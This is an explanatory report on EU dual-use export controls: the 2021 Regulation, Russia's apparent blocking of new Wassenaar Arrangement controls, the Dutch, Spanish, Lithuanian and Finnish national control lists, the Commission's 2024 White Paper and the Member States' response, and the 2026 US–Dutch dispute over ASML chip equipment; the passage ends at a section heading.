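# The EU Dual-Use Regulation and the response to the Wassenaar deadlock

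## How the EU controls dual-use exports, and how one state can block new controls

Dual-use items are goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. Bromley and Brockmann (2021), in *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, point out that they include parts for nuclear reactors, software for self-driving cars and chemicals that go into toothpaste. Exporters need an export authorisation, a licence from a national authority, before a controlled item leaves the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, sets out the rules. Its core is Annex I, a common list of over 1,800 items that need an authorisation in all 27 Member States.

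Most of that list comes from four informal groups of governments, the multilateral regimes, which agree on new entries that the EU then copies into its own law. The regime for electronics and computers is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, new Wassenaar controls have therefore required the consent of a state that the EU sanctions.

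### From classification to authorisation

If a German company wants to sell nickel alloy powder to an engine maker in India, it must first classify the powder by comparing it with Annex I. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace and propulsion, and every entry has a code, such as 0A001 for nuclear reactors. Metal alloy powders come under 1C002, which sets technical conditions for both the alloy and the production process. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the November 2025 version added ultrasonic atomisation, which uses vibration to break molten metal into droplets, to the processes in this entry. Some powders made that way may therefore need an export authorisation that they did not need before the change.

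If the powder meets the conditions, the company applies to the authority of the Member State where it is established. It must name the end-user, the country of destination and the intended use, normally with a signed end-use statement. The authority then weighs international commitments, sanctions, its own government's foreign and security policy, and the risk that the buyer diverts the goods, as Article 15 of the Regulation requires. It must also check whether another Member State has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, consult that state, which has ten working days to reply. The earlier refusal is not binding, so Germany may approve a sale that France refused, provided it explains the decision to the other Member States and the Commission. Another Member State can block the authorisation only if the powder is stored on its territory.

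There is no common deadline for deciding on export authorisations. Bromley and Brockmann report that the European Parliament wanted authorities to decide within 30 days, but the Member States considered that unworkable. Once a company has its authorisation, it can ship from any port in the EU.

An individual authorisation covers one exporter and one end-user. A global authorisation lets one exporter serve several end-users or countries. General authorisations are open to every exporter who meets their conditions. The general authorisation that companies use most, EU001, covers exports to ten close partners, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom.

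If the powder does not meet the conditions in Annex I, the company can normally export it without an authorisation. The main exception is the catch-all control in Article 4. It requires an authorisation for an unlisted item once an authority informs the exporter that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, for a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for illegally exported military goods. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it and wait for the authority to decide. The control has limited reach because the notice usually goes privately to one company, as the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) explains, and a competitor with the same product may never hear of it. Articles 9 and 10 offer a broader option, national control lists.

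### How much trade the system covers

National authorities authorised dual-use trade worth EUR 77.6 billion in 2024, about 3% of all goods exports from the EU, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published in June. They refused 487 applications, worth EUR 0.2 billion.

That is roughly one refusal for every 38 of the year's 18,549 individual authorisations. These are a fairer comparison than the total of 133,470 authorisations and notifications, because 89,388 of that total were uses of EU general authorisations, where no official examines each sale in advance. Companies that expect a refusal may also never apply, so the count of refusals understates the effect of the controls by an unknown amount.

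Equipment for making and testing semiconductors accounted for 9% of the value of individual and general authorisations, and exports to China for 25%. These two types make up 44% of the total authorised value. The shares leave out global authorisations, the largest type at EUR 36.5 billion, because national practice differs too much for the Commission to break down their value by item or destination.

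The two shares cannot be combined to show how much chipmaking equipment the EU exports to China. The Commission records EUR 3.2 billion of chipmaking equipment under general authorisations, which is most of that 9%, and exports under general authorisations go overwhelmingly to the United States, the United Kingdom and other partners. China's share comes mainly from individual authorisations, where it was the top destination with EUR 9.6 billion. If European firms sold a lot of chipmaking equipment to China under global authorisations in 2024, these figures would not show it.

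### A common list and national decisions

The EU has a say in dual-use export controls, despite their closeness to national security, because of two European Court of Justice judgments of 17 October 1995. In *Leifer*, a criminal case against three exporters, the Court held that rules preventing or restricting the export of certain products belong to the common commercial policy, the EU's trade policy, even if the products are dual-use. In *Werner*, a dispute between a German manufacturer and the German state, it held that a foreign policy or security purpose does not take such a measure out of trade policy. The European Commission still cites both cases in the White Paper as the basis for its role.

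The list is therefore EU law, directly binding in every Member State, and a government that wants to restrict an unlisted item needs a provision of EU law that allows it. National authorities still decide each application. Member States make different goods and have different ties with buyers, and Bromley and Brockmann describe true convergence in how states apply the controls as a goal that has always been elusive. So one authority can refuse a sale that another considers harmless, even though both are applying the same entry in the list.

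The current Regulation is a recast, or full replacement, of a 2009 regulation. The Commission began a review in 2011 and published its proposal in September 2016. Parliament and Council then argued for years, mainly over surveillance technology. They reached a political agreement on 9 November 2020, according to European Sources Online, and the new text came into force on 9 September 2021.

Article 5 of the recast regulation created a catch-all control for cyber-surveillance items that might be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The recast also extended controls to technical assistance, including training given to residents of non-EU countries while they are in the EU, and added general authorisations for encryption and for technology transfers within a corporate group. It required the Commission to publish fuller licensing data, which are the source of the figures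 above. It also made it possible for one Member State's national control list to have effect in the others.

The Member States gave up less on catch-all controls. Bromley and Brockmann write that the Commission had wanted a catch-all decision in one country to apply across the EU. Under the adopted Article 4, a state that imposes such a control informs the others unless it considers the matter too sensitive, and they need only give the information "due consideration". The legislators also kept the link between Annex I and the multilateral regimes, which seemed unproblematic in 2021.

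### How a new control normally reaches Annex I

The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use items, so in practice it covers most advanced technology. Members of the four regimes promise to apply the agreed lists and do so through their own laws, because the regimes cannot impose controls themselves.

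The EU itself belongs only to the Australia Group, and not all its Member States belong to every other export control regime. When the White Paper appeared, Cyprus was outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and eight Member States were outside the Missile Technology Control Regime. These states must still apply every control that the EU copies from a regime they don't belong to.

A new Wassenaar control starts as a proposal from a member. Technical experts work on the text during the year, and the plenary, the governing body of all members, normally meets in December and decides by consensus. The Commission then consults national experts and adopts a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of a law under a power granted by that law. Parliament and Council have two months to object, and either can extend the period by two more. They can reject the act but not amend it. If neither objects, the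 new Annex I takes effect in all 27 Member States on the same day.

The updates have come at regular intervals. The *Summary of amendments to Regulation EU 2021/821 for 2024* traces that year's changes to regime decisions made between June and December 2023. The Commission adopted the changes on 5 September 2024, and they took effect on 8 November. The November 2025 version drew on the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, published about eleven months earlier. In September 2026 the Commission announced the next update, which was based on 2025 decisions in three of the regimes and some further commitments by Member States, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). That update took effect on 20 November 2026.

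A year's delay between agreeing on a control and applying it does little harm when the technology moves slowly. Failure to agree is a more serious problem, because the Commission can use its standing power over Annex I only to follow commitments that governments have accepted. If a proposal fails in Vienna, the Commission cannot use that power to add the control.

### What Russia has blocked, and how anyone knows

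Because Wassenaar decisions require consensus, a single member can block a new entry on the control list without giving public reasons. It can also block changes to the rules or the membership, as the European Commission notes. The other 41 members therefore cannot expel Russia or switch to majority voting unless Russia agrees.

Talks in the Wassenaar Arrangement are confidential. It publishes its lists and a short statement by the chair after each plenary, but no record of failed proposals or of who opposed them, so the veto is hard to document. The Commission wrote cautiously in its White Paper that Russia "is reported" to have blocked important Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies. The footnote cites only the 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee by Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls. The Commission added a think-tank paper to support its broader statement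 that Russia is hampering new controls in three regimes, including the missile and nuclear groups.

That is thin public evidence. But the Commission works with governments that took part in the discussions, since 26 of the 27 Member States belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Later in the same White Paper, the Commission drops the hedge and proposes adding to Annex I the items that Member States had supported but the regimes failed to adopt because of a blockage by "certain members, in particular Russia". The proposal makes little sense unless governments know which items these are.

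*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure to agree on several additions in 2025 to a Russian veto, without qualification. It also notes that a growing number of states have since adopted controls on items first proposed and discussed in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Their adoption shows that the proposals existed and had wide support, but not who opposed them. Russia has very likely blocked several controls on advanced technology, but how many, and on what grounds, is not public.

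The blockage is also only partial. In 2024, with Russia still a member, the plenary adopted new controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) names sub-orbital spacecraft and technology for producing metal alloy powders for high-performance 3D printing. Two years earlier, in the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the chair reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". The war is not the only possible explanation for this, because the pandemic had kept the plenary from meeting since 2019.

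The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names no new control for the following year. It lists updated and clarified entries, including some on lasers and imaging sensors, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer have military significance. Russia therefore appears to allow maintenance of the lists and an occasional addition while blocking particular proposals. The chairs' statements do not reveal this dispute. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the Wassenaar secretariat, did not reveal it either, telling a conference on the arms trade in August 2026 that the lists are updated every year, which is correct but leaves out the proposals that failed.

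South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, and the programme included the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No outcome was public by 5 December.

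## National control lists: the Dutch, Spanish and Lithuanian cases

A government can control an item on its own without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. Article 9 of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation lets a Member State ban, or require authorisation for, the export of dual-use items not listed in Annex I. The permitted grounds are public security, which includes preventing terrorism, and human rights, but not protecting a technological lead. Spain, the Netherlands and Lithuania adopted national control lists within a month of each other in 2023.

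### What Articles 9 and 10 require

The state adopts the control under its own law, then notifies the Commission and the other Member States without delay, giving its precise reasons. If the measure is a national control list, the state must also describe the items. Nobody else has to approve the list or see it before adoption. The Commission publishes the list in all the EU's official languages in the Compilation, the official collection of national control lists, and must publish an update whenever a state reports a change.

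Once the Commission has published a Member State's national control list, Article 10 allows other Member States to require authorisation for exports of the listed items in certain cases. For example, if Spain's published list required an authorisation for a type of etching machine, a Danish company would need one to export the same type if the Danish authority had informed it that the machine was or might be intended for a use that raises public security or human rights concerns. Denmark would then have to inform its customs service and, where appropriate, the Commission and the other Member States. If it refused the authorisation, it would have to notify the Commission and all the other Member States.

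Article 9 does not make other EU states recognise a national control, and Article 10 only permits them to act on it. If the Danish authority never informs the company, the machine can leave Denmark without an authorisation. The words "shall be required" in Article 10 can easily be misread as making one state's control binding across the EU. The title of *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*, a summary of the first Compilation, encourages that misreading, although the summary itself correctly uses "may".

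Article 10 is still useful because it covers any use that raises public security concerns, while the catch-all control in Article 4 covers only certain weapons-related and military uses. Denmark could therefore use Article 10 to stop a worrying sale to a country under no arms embargo without writing its own list.

### The three lists of 2023

The Dutch government adopted its list on 23 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It covers equipment for making advanced chips, above all lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It also covers the protective films used in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, several machines that deposit very thin layers of material, and related software and technology.

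The European Commission's *Zestawienie krajowych wykazów kontrolnych* (2023), the Polish edition of the first Compilation, gives the technical limits. The Dutch list covers every lithography machine whose light source has a wavelength below 193 nanometres. At 193 nanometres or more, it covers only machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align a new layer with the one beneath it to within 1.50 nanometres. The feature size is the wavelength multiplied by 0.25 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles over which the lens takes in light. A 193-nanometre machine with an aperture of 1.35 therefore reaches about 36 nanometres, and the list covers it if its alignment is precise enough. With an aperture of 0.93, the result is about 52 nanometres, so the list does not cover the machine.

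The European Commission attributes the Dutch controls to rapid advances in chip technology and mentions discussions with international partners. The United States had controlled advanced chipmaking equipment since October 2022, and Japan had adopted its own controls on 23 May 2023. The timing suggests that the Netherlands was joining other supplier countries at least as much as filling a gap left by Russia's veto. The list requires an authorisation for exports to any destination outside the EU, but it does not ban exports or single out China. ASML, the main manufacturer of lithography machines, is Dutch and must apply to the Dutch authorities, so the list had a wide effect even if no other Member State acted on it.

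Spain published its list on 31 May 2023, citing public security, and it took effect a week later. It covers quantum computers on a sliding scale. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needs an authorisation only if its error rate in a standard two-qubit operation is at most 1 in 10,000. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for machines with 100 to 199 qubits. A machine with 2,000 or more qubits needs an authorisation whatever its error rate.

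The Commission's short description of the Spanish list also mentions additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, but the entry covers only equipment for making explosive, pyrotechnic or propellant devices out of energetic materials. Other entries cover dry-etching machines, electron microscopes for imaging chips, and software that reconstructs a chip's circuit layout from such images. Spain also controls the technology for making a newer type of transistor, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides.

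Lithuania's list of 28 June 2023 is closer to a sanction. The government wanted to reduce the ability of foreign states to wage war on Ukraine, which it described as a threat to Lithuania's security. The list uses customs categories instead of technical limits. These categories include integrated circuits, ball bearings, lathes, telephones, electric motors and goods vehicles, according to the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), a collection of national measures published in May. Lithuania bans the export of these goods through its road crossings with non-EU countries, which lead to Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad.

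Separate EU sanctions already stopped many sensitive goods from going to Russia, so the Lithuanian ban probably matters most for goods declared for another country and driven through Russia or Belarus. The ban applies according to where goods cross the border, whoever exports them, so as worded, it would also stop a German company's lorry. That lorry could drive on to Latvia, which also borders both countries and where the ban does not apply.

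The Lithuanian list was missing from the first Compilation, published on 20 October 2023. A likely reason is that Article 10 applies only where another state "imposes an authorisation requirement", and Lithuania had imposed a ban.

### A Spanish product sold through another Member State

In its White Paper, the Commission gives the example of a Spanish company that cannot export a product from Spain to a non-EU country. The company sells the product to a customer in another Member State without a similar control. Spain's list applies only to exports from the EU, so this sale needs no authorisation. The customer then legally exports the product from the second state.

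The second state could stop the product under Article 10, and if Spain has formally refused an authorisation, Spain will have notified it of the refusal. But the second state's authority would have to discover that the new owner plans to export the same product, and inform that owner before the goods leave. A company that expects a refusal may never apply in Spain, in which case Spain would have no refusal to report.

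The Commission's example omits a safeguard in Article 11(2). A Member State may require an authorisation for a sale to another Member State if the seller or the authority knows the product will end up outside the EU, the direct export would need an authorisation, and nobody will process the product on the way. In the May 2026 *Information Note*, 13 states, including the Netherlands, report that they have extended their controls in this way. Spain reports that it has not, so it has left this loophole wider than the Regulation requires.

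Article 11(2) would not close this gap completely. A buyer can hide the final destination, or may not decide to export until after the purchase, and the Regulation forbids checks at the EU's internal borders for this purpose. The Commission calls the practice "forum shopping" and presents it as a risk but cites no actual case.

### The Commission's criticisms and the case for national lists

Forum shopping is one of four criticisms in the White Paper. The Commission argues that it puts companies in states with stricter controls at a disadvantage, leads importers to change suppliers, and may deter governments from adopting controls.

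It also objects that a state need not consult anyone before adopting a list, even though a control may disrupt supply chains in other Member States or provoke retaliation against the whole EU. If a non-EU country challenged a Dutch control at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend it on behalf of the EU.

Another criticism is that nobody can predict which states will act on a published list, or when. The state that wrote the list does not learn whether others are using it, because they must report refusals but not the exports they allow. Most Member States were using the Compilation, or planning to, through individual notices like those used for catch-all controls. The Commission accepts this as legitimate, but private notices have the same limited reach here as under Article 4.

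The remaining criticism is that national law gives some Member States no legal basis for adopting a list under Article 9. Others cannot adopt public measures under Article 10 and have to send private notices. As a result, exporters cannot look up which national controls apply in each Member State. Part of the difficulty is that Article 10 applies only when the authority has informed the exporter, and it does not specify whether a public announcement to all exporters would be enough.

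The first argument for national lists is speed. The Dutch controls took effect ten weeks after adoption and the Spanish ones a week after publication, while a new Wassenaar control can take about eleven months to reach Annex I even when every member agrees. Coordination was much slower, as the Commission published the Compilation nearly five months after Spain published its list and almost four months after the Netherlands adopted its controls. Until then, no other state could use Article 10 for these items.

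Governments are also responsible for national security, and the state where a product is made usually knows most about it and its buyers. That state can act on its own intelligence without persuading the other 26 member states, and its parliament can hold ministers to account for the decision.

How well a national list works depends on who makes the item. For ASML's machines, a Dutch list achieves most of what an EU list would. But companies in several Member States can supply quantum computers or their components, so a purely Spanish control could mainly move the business elsewhere. Of the four problems, the lack of consultation is the easiest to solve while keeping national lists, and the Commission later proposed a Recommendation on coordinating them. Uneven uptake is harder to solve because Article 10 leaves the choice to each state.

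### From the first Compilation to July 2026

The Compilation has grown slowly. The first edition contained only the Spanish and Dutch lists. Nearly three years later, Finland was the only new contributor (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*).

| State | October 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography and deposition equipment, EUV protective films, related software and technology | Lithography, deposition, etching and metrology (measuring) equipment, related software and technology |
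| Spain | Quantum computers, 3D printing of energetic materials, chip etching and imaging equipment | Quantum computers, 3D printing of energetic materials, chip manufacturing and inspection equipment, ammonium nitrate, surveillance and interception systems |
| Finland | No list | High-performance chips such as those used for AI, related computers and technology |

The Finnish list was longer until the November 2025 version of Annex I took over most of its items, leaving mainly advanced chips and the computers built with them on the national list.

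These three lists are a small part of what Member States control nationally. In the May 2026 *Information Note*, 19 of the 27 Member States report measures under Article 9, although several are only general powers to act. Italy requires authorisation to export piston engines usable in aircraft or drones to Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. France has controlled quantum computers and equipment for making advanced electronic components since 2024. Germany has a long list of its own. None of these measures appears in the Compilation, and the Commission holds that publishing a national measure elsewhere has no particular legal effect in other Member States.

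Germany's entries on quantum computers use the same numerical thresholds as Spain's, starting at 34 qubits, and the two countries' entries on electron microscopes and dry etching are nearly identical. The two governments probably drew on the same international discussions, since the Commission notes that some national lists build on talks in the multilateral regimes. But the German entries exempt exports to the ten EU001 partners, including the United States, while the Spanish entries in the first Compilation apply to every destination outside the EU. Under these texts, a Spanish company needs an authorisation to sell a listed quantum computer to an American laboratory, while a German company does not.

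Little evidence shows how often states have used Article 10. The White Paper states that most states were using or planning to use individual notices, but gives no names, numbers or products. The Regulation does not require the Commission to publish such notices, and the *Information Note* has no section on Article 10. States may have stopped important sales this way without any public trace. The public record does show that governments have written their own lists, with similar technical limits but different exemptions.

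### The Dutch controls and Washington

The Dutch list did not settle the Netherlands' dispute with the United States over ASML's sales to China. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to oppose a bill in Congress called the MATCH Act. ASML could no longer sell its EUV machines to China, and the bill would extend the restrictions to its machines using deep ultraviolet light, an older technology (24matins, *L’Europe conteste le nouveau tour de vis américain sur les puces*, 2026).

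In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) explains that the bill would force ASML to follow the same restrictions as its American competitors, under threat of US sanctions. In effect, even with Dutch authorisation, ASML could no longer sell new chipmaking machines to China, which accounts for about a fifth of its revenue, or service those already there. The White House would have some discretion over enforcement, but Reiners warns that ending servicing could lead China to retaliate against the Netherlands or Europe as a whole.

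By early December, supporters of the MATCH Act were trying to attach it to the annual US defence bill and pass it before the end-of-year recess. The act would give allies 150 days to match the American rules, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The report also cites a JPMorgan estimate of a 10% cut in ASML's expected revenue for 2028. Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the effort, argues that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry.

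The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, then took up the objection, saying after a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026 that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also defended European export controls as "effective" and insisted that there was "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at the meeting, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that relies on POLITICO.

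The claim of "no leakage" is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2024 warning that exporters could avoid national controls by exporting through another Member State. The claim is plausible for ASML's machines, which are few, very large and made by one company. For other items on national lists, nobody outside government can check it, because states do not have to report the exports they allow.

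The dispute bears out another argument in the White Paper, that a Member State with a valuable technology faces pressure from allies and threats of retaliation from the countries it restricts, and would bargain from a stronger position as part of the EU. The Dutch government has replied to Washington that the Netherlands must decide on its own export controls as a matter of national sovereignty. A government could use the same argument against letting Brussels decide.

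## The 2024 White Paper and the governments' answer

The European Commission published its White Paper on export controls on 24 January 2024 to start a discussion before proposing any law. The paper proposed expanding Annex I to include items that the multilateral regimes had failed to adopt, setting up a senior political forum, coordinating national control lists, and evaluating the Dual-Use Regulation early. The Member States replied in May 2024 through the Council of the European Union.

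### The Commission's argument

The White Paper starts from the deadlock in the multilateral regimes. The European Commission pointed out that without a regime decision, the EU has almost no legal way to adopt uniform controls. The main exception, the control on cyber-surveillance items in Article 5, was still untested and would need coordinated action by all Member States.

Governments had meanwhile begun to act alone. Besides the American, Japanese, Spanish, Dutch and Lithuanian measures, the Commission cited China's 2023 controls on gallium, germanium, graphite and advanced drones, and a draft Finnish list. It suggested that the deadlock had prompted some of these measures. This is only partly convincing, because the American chip controls targeted China and Lithuania's list responded to the war in Ukraine. Wassenaar controls do not single out countries, so a new entry on the Wassenaar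 list would not have replaced either measure.

The Commission argued that separate national lists split the single market and leave each government to face foreign pressure alone. It added that Member States do not coordinate their positions before regime meetings, so the EU has no common voice while the United States, China and Japan help decide how the world controls new technologies.

The Commission concluded that the EU needs uniform controls that it can adopt quickly, and cited the sanctions against Russia as evidence that export restrictions work when they are fast and uniform. It also asked whether a new legal provision should allow common EU controls outside the ordinary legislative procedure, which requires both Parliament and Council to adopt the text. Such a provision could have ended the EU list's dependence on the regimes, but the Commission did not include it among its four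 proposals.

The case for common controls is stronger than the case for giving the Commission new power to adopt them. Governments could also avoid a patchwork by agreeing on identical lists and introducing them on the same day. All 27 would have to take part, though, and some lack the national legislation to do so.

### What the governments accepted

In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), ministers acknowledged that a changing geopolitical environment brings new challenges, "without necessarily agreeing" with the Commission's analysis. The conclusions do not mention Russia, a blockage or foreign pressure on individual states. Ministers accepted that governments should coordinate their national lists and that controls should preserve a level playing field, but they wanted the Commission and the Member States to fully implement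 the existing Regulation first.

The Dutch government was more open about the regimes. In a written exchange with the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2024), it agreed that the regimes were increasingly failing to take important decisions. It considered the problem most pressing in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime, but would not discuss individual countries' positions because the negotiations are confidential. This is better evidence of a blockage than the testimony and think-tank papers that the Commission cited, because it comes from a government that takes part in the talks, although it does not identify Russia.

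The Dutch also recognised the risk of a patchwork of national lists. But in May 2024, when few such lists existed, they knew of no case of forum shopping and described the proposals as a way to stop it from becoming a real problem later.

The governments disagreed with the Commission about speed. In *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Exportcontrole*, the Dutch trade minister, van Leeuwen (2024), wrote that responsiveness matters but that speed is not an aim in itself, because technical negotiations over what to control take time. He also criticised the comparison with the Russia sanctions. Sanctions are meant to change the behaviour of a particular actor, while export controls apply to all countries and are used to check that each sale has a safe end-use. The Commission had also noted that the two have different legal bases and objectives. The sanctions therefore show that the EU can act quickly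 in an emergency, but not that it can set technical limits for quantum computers as quickly.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about who has the power to decide on controls. The Council insisted that national controls "remain a Member State competence" and serve national security. The Dutch government told parliament that the Commission has a facilitating role, and that its power to extend Annex I is limited by the Member States' right to decide what to control.

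Both sides can cite the EU treaties, which make trade policy an exclusive EU power but leave national security to each Member State. The 1995 judgments in *Leifer* and *Werner*, which treat export controls as trade policy, favour the Commission. On that view, Parliament and Council could narrow the freedom that Article 9 gives governments. The Dutch government saw no support among Member States for a transfer of powers, so the legal argument had little practical effect.

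### The public consultation and industry

The European Commission consulted the public on the White Paper from 2 February to 30 April 2024. According to its June 2026 report, it received 23 replies, too few to show what exporters in general wanted. The published positions of industry associations are more informative because each association represents many companies.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported a more coordinated approach to end the problems caused by individual national lists and by regimes that no longer function properly, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. DIGITALEUROPE, the European association for the same industry, also asked for consistent controls across the EU in its *Contribution to public consultation on white paper on export controls* (2024), but it defended negotiation in frameworks such as Wassenaar as a way to avoid the pitfalls of unilateral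 controls.

The *White Paper on Export Controls* (AmCham EU, 2024), from the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union, which speaks for American companies in Europe, proposed four stricter tests for any new control. The item should not be widely available outside the EU, regulators should be able to define it clearly, buyers should not be able to get around the control easily, and partner countries should be willing to adopt similar rules. If an item fails one of these tests, European exporters are likely to lose sales while the targeted buyers still obtain the item.

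These tests give different results for chips and quantum computers. The supply chain for advanced chips has a few chokepoints, such as lithography machines, where controls can work. In AmCham EU's view, quantum computers still consisted largely of general-purpose electronics and optical parts available worldwide, so controls would probably be ineffective and would hold back innovation. China was also the only or main supplier of some of the components and materials, including laser crystals, and could retaliate by withholding them.

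AmCham EU wanted controls "only on a multilateral basis" and complained that the Commission had not explained how it would organise cooperation outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. It named the G7, NATO and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council as places to coordinate, so it could have accepted a new entry in Annex I if the main supplier countries introduced the same control. If "multilateral" instead meant a consensus that includes Russia, the condition would rule out every item that Russia blocks.

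The defence industry was more protective of national governments' powers. SOFF, the Swedish security and defence industry association, published a statement supporting national representation in the regimes and national sovereignty over export controls. It called for the 2021 Regulation to be fully applied before any revision, which was close to the Council's position. Defence companies depend on their own governments for orders and export licences, which may explain why their position differed from the digital industry's.

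### Adding blocked items to Annex I

The Commission described two ways to add the blocked items. It could propose a law amending Annex I under the ordinary legislative procedure, or adopt a delegated act itself under Article 17 of the Regulation.

Article 17 ties changes made by delegated act to commitments that the Member States or the EU have accepted as members of the regimes, or to international treaties. If every EU government in the Wassenaar Arrangement supports a control on a type of quantum computer but Russia blocks it, the Arrangement adopts nothing, and the governments that supported the control have not yet committed themselves to anything. The Commission therefore said that it could consider a delegated act if Member States could confirm in future that they had made such commitments internationally.

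The Council rejected the legislative route as "unsuitable" because it would not reflect these commitments in an efficient and sustainable way. Van Leeuwen gave fuller reasons, describing the procedure as long, labour-intensive and uncertain in its outcome. The 2021 recast supports that view, since it took more than four years from proposal to adoption, although a short amendment adding a few items would probably have been less contentious.

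Ministers instead invited the Commission to analyse, together with the Member States, whether Article 17 could be used to add items temporarily. The additions would be based on commitments that Member States accept "in the framework of" the regimes and as members of them. This wording does not require the regime itself to have adopted the control. The word "temporarily", which the Commission had not used for this proposal, suggests that governments saw the additions as a stopgap until the regimes could agree again.

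The Dutch government was willing to explore this reading but warned that it would break with the existing interpretation and set a precedent that other regime members would notice. It first wanted to understand the legal and other consequences. If EU states base common controls on a failed proposal, other members may conclude that consensus matters less, and the regimes could become less useful for confidential technical discussion.

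In the exchange with the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch party D66 raised a different objection, that if every Member State had to support an addition, Hungary could block it and Russia might still influence the EU's list indirectly. The Dutch government replied that discussions were at a very early stage and that an effective common system needs the support of all Member States. The governments preferred Article 17, which gave them more control over the decision. The legislative route would have avoided the problem D66 raised, because the Council can adopt such a law by qualified majority. It would also have allowed the European Parliament to amend the list, which it cannot do with a delegated act.

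The Commission later used delegated acts for such items, starting with the September 2025 list update. Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis called that step "vital for the economic security of European companies", according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual use technologies*.

### A forum for political coordination

The Commission also proposed a forum in which senior officials from the Member States and the Commission would develop common positions and prepare action abroad. The Dutch government liked the idea because, in its experience, the Council's Working Party on Dual Use Goods mostly discussed technical questions. The government wanted the Council to lead the forum and suggested extra meetings of the working party at senior level. D66 preferred a forum led by the Commission.

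Bromley, Béraud-Sudreau and Maletta, then researchers at SIPRI, thought the forum could do much more. They wanted it to cover arms as well as dual-use items, because the EU regulates the two through separate instruments and bodies, while the same national ministries often handle both. It could also discuss sensitive destinations and help improve enforcement, at a time when investigators were finding European components in Russian weapons. They expected Member States to strongly resist any radical limit on their final say over exports, but thought the forum could do much without one.

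The Council replied that its working party was already the designated forum. It encouraged the Member State holding its six-month presidency to organise periodic high-level meetings of the group, in a secure and confidential format if necessary. This met the request for senior discussion but gave the Commission no new body to lead.

No separate forum appears to have emerged by late 2026. In its June 2026 report, the Commission wrote that it had been "actively moving forward" on all four proposals, but the coordination it described for 2024 took place in existing expert groups. Ministers may have held their high-level meetings in private, so political coordination may have improved without a new forum.

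### The Recommendation on national lists

The Commission intended to adopt a Recommendation on coordinating national lists before its term ended in 2024. A government would notify the Commission and the other governments of a new list before adopting it, and they could comment. The Commission would also be ready to issue opinions on lists that might affect the security of several Member States or the interests of the EU as a whole.

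The Council wanted the Recommendation to respect each state's freedom to act on national security, allow for differences between legal systems and avoid too much paperwork. It also expected to adopt the text jointly with the Commission. The result was Recommendation 2025/683 of 8 April 2025. The Council approved the annex on 14 April, and the Commission announced the Recommendation two days later, about 15 months after the White Paper, in *EU bolsters economic security with Recommendation on export controls* (2025).

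The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025) contains 15 points. It recommends that a government planning a list tell the others what risk it has identified, send them a draft and consider their comments. Governments with similar plans should design their lists together and try to adopt them at the same time. After adoption, they should exchange information on how they apply the controls, including any use of Article 10. New lists should use technical limits and codes like those of the regimes, which would make them easier for other states to adopt.

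None of this is compulsory, because EU recommendations are not binding. Even so, eight of the 15 points include the words "on a voluntary basis", which shows how carefully the governments protected their freedom. The annex also gives the Commission less than it had sought. The Commission may provide "relevant comments" on a draft, but the annex does not mention formal opinions or the interests of the EU as a whole.

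The Recommendation addresses the complaint that states adopt lists without consulting each other, but only if states choose to follow it. It cannot create a legal basis for controls in countries whose national law lacks one. The Commission has added functions to the secure electronic system shared by licensing authorities so that they can exchange information on national lists and notify the Commission when they use Article 10. The system could eventually show how often states act on each other's lists, but the Commission has published no figures on its use.

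### The evaluation that came on schedule

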